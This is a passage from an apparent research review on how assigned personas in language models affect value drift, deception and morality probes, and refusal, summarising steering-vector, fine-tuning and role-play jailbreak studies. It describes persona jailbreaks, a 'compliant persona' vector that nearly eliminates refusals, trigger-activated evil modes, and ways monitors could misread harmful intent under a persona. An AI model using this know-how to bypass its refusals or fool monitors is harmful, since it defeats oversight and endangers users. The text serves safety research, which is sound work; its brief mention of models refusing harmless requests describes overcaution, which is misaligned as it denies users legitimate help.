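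Most combinations of model, persona and method had high adoption and low drift, and none had high drift without adoption. The table shows GPT-4.1 playing Voldemort, with much the same introduction in every case.

| How the model got the persona | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning that applies only inside special tags | 0.59 | 0.09 |
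| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The full prompt told the model to answer all questions in character. With only the sentence "You are Lord Voldemort", the adoption score was still 0.85, but the drift was much smaller, at 0.18. This suggests that much of the shift toward Voldemort's values comes from the instruction to answer as he would. Comparisons between studies should therefore take prompt wording into account, since the historical and political prompts both told the model how to respond.

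The system prompt's high score shows that prompting doesn't always produce low drift. GPT-4.1 readily adopted personas when prompted, but Claude Haiku resisted them, scoring 0.35 for adoption compared with Llama's 0.96. Low drift is also less informative for benign characters, because the measure counts only movement towards harm. A model that fully adopted Marie Curie's values would still score near zero. Most scores are based on eight samples per question. All of them measure behaviour, so they can't show whether the model's answers as Voldemort came with any change in what it represents as good.

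Telling a model its name can also change which beliefs it acts on. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a model trained on invented documents stating that Qwen3 believes a false claim. The model acted as if it believed the claim only when the system prompt identified it as Qwen3. The effect was weaker for beliefs that would harm the user. This fits the idea that a model can store beliefs as facts about a character and use them when a prompt selects that character, but the evidence is again only behavioural.

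### Monitors trained without a persona

Developers can use probes to monitor a running model for deception or harmful intent, and they often train these probes on the default assistant. Kozlowski and colleagues show that such a probe can classify ordinary examples almost perfectly and still classify a contested claim differently when the persona changes. A developer who tested the probe only on ordinary examples, even under several personas, would probably miss this problem.

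The morality probe's steady accuracy on everyday actions offers only limited reassurance, because liberals and conservatives agree on cases such as whether it is wrong to lie to an employer to skip work. A persona like Voldemort wouldn't agree, and no published test has applied a fixed morality probe to a persona who rejects everyday morality. If the probe's readings follow the character there, as they do on political disputes, a monitor could rate a cruel plan as acceptable when the model is playing a cruel character, which is when monitoring matters most. This prediction extrapolates from political disputes to serious harm, and the model's resistance to denying climate change suggests that some judgements may not change with the persona.

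A lie detector could also raise false alarms if it flags any statement that differs from a fixed reading of what the model represents as true. Under a historical persona, it would flag every sentence about the aether, though nobody is being deceived. If a prompt or training has really shifted the reading, the detector would miss the contradiction with what the model said elsewhere. Sturgeon and colleagues argue that a model that contradicts itself between contexts may therefore not be lying. Kozlowski and colleagues also cite work by Lampinen and colleagues in which the direction that separates factual from non-factual statements flipped during a conversation as the model took on a role, so a monitor that works at the start of a conversation may not work at the end.

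The most direct remedy is to train probes on cases where the persona's answer differs from the truth, as the Anthropic researchers did with planted facts. Applying the probes at the end of the claim, as well as at the last token before the reply, would also help. If the two readings disagree, the model may be about to assert something it still encodes as false. This could be role-play or a lie, and the monitor would need information about the persona to distinguish them.

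## How persona and refusal interact inside the model

Persona prompts can make a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. A single mechanism might control both the character a model plays and its tendency to refuse, in which case making the character more reckless would itself make the model less likely to refuse. There might instead be two separate mechanisms, one of which affects the other. If neither affected the other, persona jailbreaks would have to work in some other way, such as by disguising the purpose of the request.

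Training experiments suggest that persona and refusal involve at least two mechanisms. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o and a "helpful-only" version trained to answer every request. The helpful-only version scored 7% on a test for malicious or unethical answers because of problems in a few narrow areas, but it wasn't malicious in general. After training on bad advice, it became broadly malicious, much as the ordinary version did. So a model can lack refusal training without playing a malicious character, and it can acquire such a character even when it has few refusals to lose. These experiments don't show whether the character affects refusal in a model that has both.

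### Early evidence from the perceived user

In *Who's asking?* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues tested whether a model's representation of the user affects refusal. They gave Llama 2 13B chat 100 indirectly worded harmful requests, and it responded to 39% of them. They computed vectors for kinds of user, such as selfish or altruistic. Subtracting the "selfish user" vector at layer 13 of 40 raised the response rate to 52%, while subtracting a refusal vector raised it only to about 42%.

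To see why, the researchers inserted the altered activations into a second prompt and had the model describe them in words. When they subtracted the selfish vector, the model gave more innocent explanations of the same requests. For example, it described a request for misinformation as coming from someone who wanted a fictional study to make readers think critically. Subtracting the vector had apparently changed how the model interpreted the request. This change in representation could reduce refusals without altering the refusal mechanism itself.

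The study also reports that harmful content can still be decoded from earlier layers when the model refuses. The researchers sent activations from layers after the 13th straight to the output step, which raised the response rate from 39% to 56%. However, the 56% counts every request that got a response from at least one of the layers tested. The best single layer reached only 40%, so some of the increase may come from trying many layers.

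The selfish-user and refusal vectors had a cosine of 0.88, but much of that similarity may reflect a shared answer format rather than a single mechanism. The researchers built all their vectors from yes-or-no questions, and even the vectors for refusing and fulfilling requests, which should be opposites, were very similar in the early layers.

Describing a user's trait in a prompt can affect refusal quite differently from adding a vector for the same trait. Most of the unflattering descriptions lowered the response rate, but only one of the flattering ones ("curious") raised it significantly. The descriptions also made the model refuse harmless requests more often. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the model treats users who praise themselves as less trustworthy.

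### A vector for compliance

Zhong and Li studied the model's own persona instead of the user's. They computed a "compliant persona" vector in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and added it at layer 20 while the models responded to 313 harmful requests. In some runs they also removed the persona direction at one layer, or added a refusal vector. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused.

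| Intervention | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 69.0 |
| Persona vector added at layer 20 | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Same, persona direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9 | 28.1 |
| Same, removed at layer 20 | 96.8 | 67.1 |
| Same, removed at layer 22 | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| Same, removed at layer 24 | 49.8 | 38.3 |
| Persona vector, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6 | 32.3 |
| Persona vector, refusal vector added at layer 14 | 2.6 | 23.0 |
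| Persona vector, refusal vector added at layer 22 | 42.8 | 69.6 |
| Persona vector, refusal vector added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5 | 70.0 |

Adding the persona vector almost eliminated refusals in Llama, but only 42% of the replies were harmful (scored as "bypass"). Another 56% were scored as "degenerate", meaning they were neither refusals nor harmful, and these were typically incoherent or off-topic. The category may also include some ordinary answers, since 26% of Qwen's replies fell into it without any intervention. Both models stayed coherent on 50 harmless questions with the vector added, so it doesn't damage their replies to every kind of question.

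The cosine between the persona and refusal directions was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li argue that directions so close to perpendicular can't simply cancel each other. This would be right if the added persona vector were small, but theirs was large. Adding a vector of length $c$ at an angle $\theta$ to the refusal direction changes the activation's projection onto that direction by $c\cos\theta$. They set $c$ to three times the length of a reference vector, so the projection fell by about 0.54 reference lengths in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen. They don't compare this drop with the projection for an ordinary refused request, so partial cancellation is still possible. Adding only the part of the persona vector perpendicular to the refusal direction would test this.

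The effect is also less surprising given how the researchers built the vector. They told the model to give full, factual answers in one set of prompts, and to withhold information, deflect and refuse in the other. They then subtracted the second set's activations from the first's, so the vector points partly away from following an instruction to refuse. The vector may have little to do with a persona in the sense of a character with a name or an outlook.

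### What removing the vector shows

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona controls whether the model expresses a refusal, and not whether it computes one. Their headline evidence is the return of refusals to 96.8% in Llama when they removed the persona direction at layer 20. But this is the layer where they added the vector, and their code performs the removal immediately after the addition. If $\hat{v}$ is the persona direction scaled to length one, the result is

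$$(h + c\hat{v}) - \bigl[(h + c\hat{v}) \cdot \hat{v}\bigr]\hat{v} = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v} .$$

The push $c$ is gone, leaving an unsteered run without the model's own component along the persona direction. The 96.8% shows that Llama can refuse without this component, but it doesn't show how the persona suppresses refusal.

The removal at layer 18 is uninformative for the opposite reason. It happens two layers before the researchers add the vector, so it could hardly undo the vector's effect. They cite its failure as part of their evidence that the persona's influence is concentrated in a band of late layers, but removal at layer 18 would fail wherever the influence lay.

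The removals at layers 22 and 24 are real tests because other layers have already processed the added vector by then. In Llama, removal at layer 22 recovered 88% of the lost refusals, so most of the effect must depend on the persona component remaining in later layers. Removal at layer 24 recovered only half. In Qwen, removal at layer 22 brought refusals slightly above their normal rate, while removal at layer 24 recovered about 17% of the loss. Much of the persona component's effect on the reply therefore seems to arise in layers 23 and 24. Removing a random direction at layer 22 did not produce this recovery, so the recovery is specific to the persona direction.

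The other argument for the conclusion is that adding the refusal vector at layer 14 did not restore refusals, while adding it at layer 22 partly did. This would make sense if the persona acts late and overrides a boost to refusal added before that point. But in Llama, 95.8% of the replies after the early addition were scored as bypasses even though they contained almost no harmful information (an average of 0.01 on a separate judge's scale from 0 to 3). A reply could count as a bypass if it lacked standard refusal phrases and a safety classifier flagged it as unsafe, so these replies might be damaged text or refusals in unusual words.

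Adding the refusal vector early, at layer 14, also cut Llama's refusals when the persona direction was removed at layer 22, from 85.9% to 31.9%. Zhong and Li accept that the early addition may cause a separate kind of failure, and they don't base their main claim on it. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, offer a possible reason. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, a refusal direction computed from an attention layer's output controlled refusals, but one computed from the accumulated residual stream, which Zhong and Li used, produced degenerate text.

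Their design also limits what they could find, because a vector added at layer 20 can't change what the first 20 layers have computed about the request. The computation there would look intact even if a real persona changed it. Their results do support the narrower claim that, in two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, late layers respond to something along the compliance direction in determining whether the model refuses. That direction is nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis (cosines of 0.10 and 0.13), so activation capping along the axis, as Lu and colleagues propose, might do little to block this change.

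### Evidence from persona prompts

A persona prompt enters at the first layer and can affect every later one, so evidence about prompts has to come from experiments that use them.

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o and looked for features that became more active with emergent misalignment. One of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to GPT-4o's activations produced answers in the style of a comic villain. The feature also responds to prompts in a model that hasn't had the training that causes emergent misalignment. The researchers recorded its peak activation on 15,000 jailbreak prompts from the internet and 15,000 harmless instructions, and had another model judge which jailbreaks described a transgressive persona in detail.

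The feature distinguished persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, which is the probability that a randomly chosen persona jailbreak activates it more than a randomly chosen harmless prompt does (chance is 0.5). The AUROC was 0.93 for distinguishing persona jailbreaks from jailbreaks without a persona, so the feature isn't just detecting attempts to get harmful answers. But it could be responding to offensive language or the description of a nasty character, even if the model hasn't adopted that character. The result shows that persona jailbreaks activate a direction that can change the model's character. It doesn't establish that this direction is why the jailbreaks work, because Wang and colleagues don't report a refusal direction for these prompts or a test of whether suppressing the feature restores refusals.

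Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, come closer to linking a character with refusal. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on answers by an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character, then gave each fine-tuned model harmful requests framed to suit its character. The evil-trained Llama gave usable harmful help 76% of the time and the evil-trained Qwen 81%, compared with 1% and 0% for the original models given the same prompts.

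A second set of models learned to be evil only when a trigger phrase appeared. With the trigger and the matching framing, they gave harmful help 89% (Llama) and 95% (Qwen) of the time. Without the trigger, they refused 95% and 97% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning had therefore not erased their ability to refuse, but whether they used it depended on which of two trained modes the input selected.

In the fine-tuned Qwen, answers to successful persona prompts had a much higher projection on the evil trait vector than answers to direct requests that failed. Su and colleagues call this evidence correlational. The vocabulary objection to trait vectors also applies, because they averaged activations over the reply, so the harmful answer itself could have raised the projection. A persona framing also doesn't automatically suppress refusal, since success rates were near zero in the unmodified models.

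Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, steered Qwen3-32B while a persona jailbreak was in the prompt. They tested 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. Without steering, the model gave clear, useful harmful help 51.1% of the time. Steering towards the Assistant reduced this to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%. The position of this model, which is about four times larger than those of Zhong and Li, along the Assistant Axis therefore affects its compliance while a persona prompt is present. But Yoo and colleagues measured harmful help, not activity along a refusal direction, so steering towards the Assistant may have made the model refuse more often or give more harmless answers in character.

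### Harm recognised but not acted on

The most direct evidence on real prompts comes from Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They tested three model families with four role-play prompts and paired each harmful request with a benign one with the same topic and form. For each pair, they compared activations at the request and at the markers that open the model's reply.

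Let $r$ be the average harmful activation minus the average benign one without role-play, and let $\delta$ be the same difference with it. The researchers measured how much of the original contrast survives as

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2} .$$

A value of 1 means the contrast along the original direction is as strong as before, and 0 means it is gone. In a two-dimensional example with $r = (4, 0)$, a role-play contrast of $(3.6, 1)$ gives 0.9, and one of $(1, 2)$ gives 0.25.

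When role-play stopped the model from refusing, the contrast stayed strong at the request but weakened at the start of the reply. It was also weaker there than in cases where the model continued to refuse. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern "safety-relay attenuation". It resembles the earlier result that template jailbreaks reduce refusal more than they change how the model encodes harm.

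Some of the weakening at the start of the reply is expected, because activations there reflect the answer the model is about to give. The strong contrast at the request is more informative, but it doesn't prove that the role-play left the encoding of harm unchanged. If the prompt made the model encode both requests as less harmful by the same amount, the change would cancel out in the subtraction.

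The interventions add causal evidence. The researchers left the role-play text in the prompt and changed the activations at the start of the reply, in the last few tokens before the answer. They either shifted these activations by the average difference between prompts with and without one part of the role-play, or replaced them with activations recorded without that part. Reversing selected changes restored refusals. So the role-play affects refusal at least partly through its effect on these activations, and the model can still refuse with the role-play in the prompt if they are changed back.

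Chowdhury and colleagues also divided each role-play prompt into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested every combination. A part that had little effect alone could matter a good deal when others were present. Adding the parts' effects inside the logistic curve described earlier would produce the same pattern, so the result does not require a complicated interaction.

Persona prompts can also add refusals. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that, early in conversations, models with an assigned persona were more likely to follow harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones than the same models without a persona. In the signal detection terms used earlier, this is a fall in discriminability. A persona that only blocked the expression of refusal would reduce both kinds of refusal. The extra refusals were especially common for questions asking for information about public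 or fictional people. As the conversations went on, the models refused more unsafe requests and behaved more like the models without a persona.

The evidence therefore fits separate mechanisms for persona and refusal that influence each other, apparently in more than one way. A change in the perceived user can make the request itself look more innocent. Role-play can leave the model's internal distinction between harmful and benign requests largely in place but weaken its effect on the reply. Zhong and Li's vector may act on this link between the distinction and the reply, but their experiment doesn't show that persona prompts use the same direction.

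### A safety prompt and a persona prompt together

Developers often give a chatbot a character and then tell it to avoid harmful content. No published experiment seems to have measured both a persona direction and a refusal direction under such a combined prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues varied the parts of a role-play prompt but not a safety prompt. Goel and colleagues measured the effect of a safety protocol on the refusal direction but did not assign a persona. Zhong and Li combined the two influences, but by adding vectors instead of using prompts.

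The combined effect of a persona and a safety prompt depends on how the persona changes the refusal signal. Suppose the signal for a harmful request is $R = 4$ without a safety prompt and $R = 6$ with one, and the model refuses with probability $\sigma(R - 2)$. A persona might subtract a fixed amount from the signal or act as a gate that lets only a fraction of it through. The table compares a persona that subtracts 3.6 from $R$ with one that lets through a tenth of it.

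| Persona | Refusal without safety prompt | Refusal with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 98% |
| Subtracts 3.6 | 17% | 60% |
| Passes on a tenth | 17% | 20% |

A persona that subtracts from refusal and one that gates it look identical until the developer adds the safety prompt. The prompt offsets much of the subtraction but has almost no effect on the gate. If personas act as gates, a developer would do better to change the persona than to strengthen the safety prompt.

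Zhong and Li's late refusal vectors raised refusals to as much as 65.5% in Llama and to the normal rate in Qwen, despite the persona vector. A strong enough refusal signal can therefore still cause refusals if it arrives at layer 22 or later. This result is consistent with subtraction, but also with a gate that acts earlier in the model. A safety prompt's signal has to pass through all the layers, so it may be less effective.

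Safety prompts could also act on the persona. "Avoid harmful content" might only strengthen the refusal signal, whereas an instruction that describes the character as careful could change which character the model plays, which might prevent the persona from weakening refusal. A blanket instruction to refuse makes some models refuse more harmless requests, and assigned personas can do the same. A chatbot given both might refuse more dangerous requests than one with the persona alone, but also more harmless requests than one with either prompt alone.
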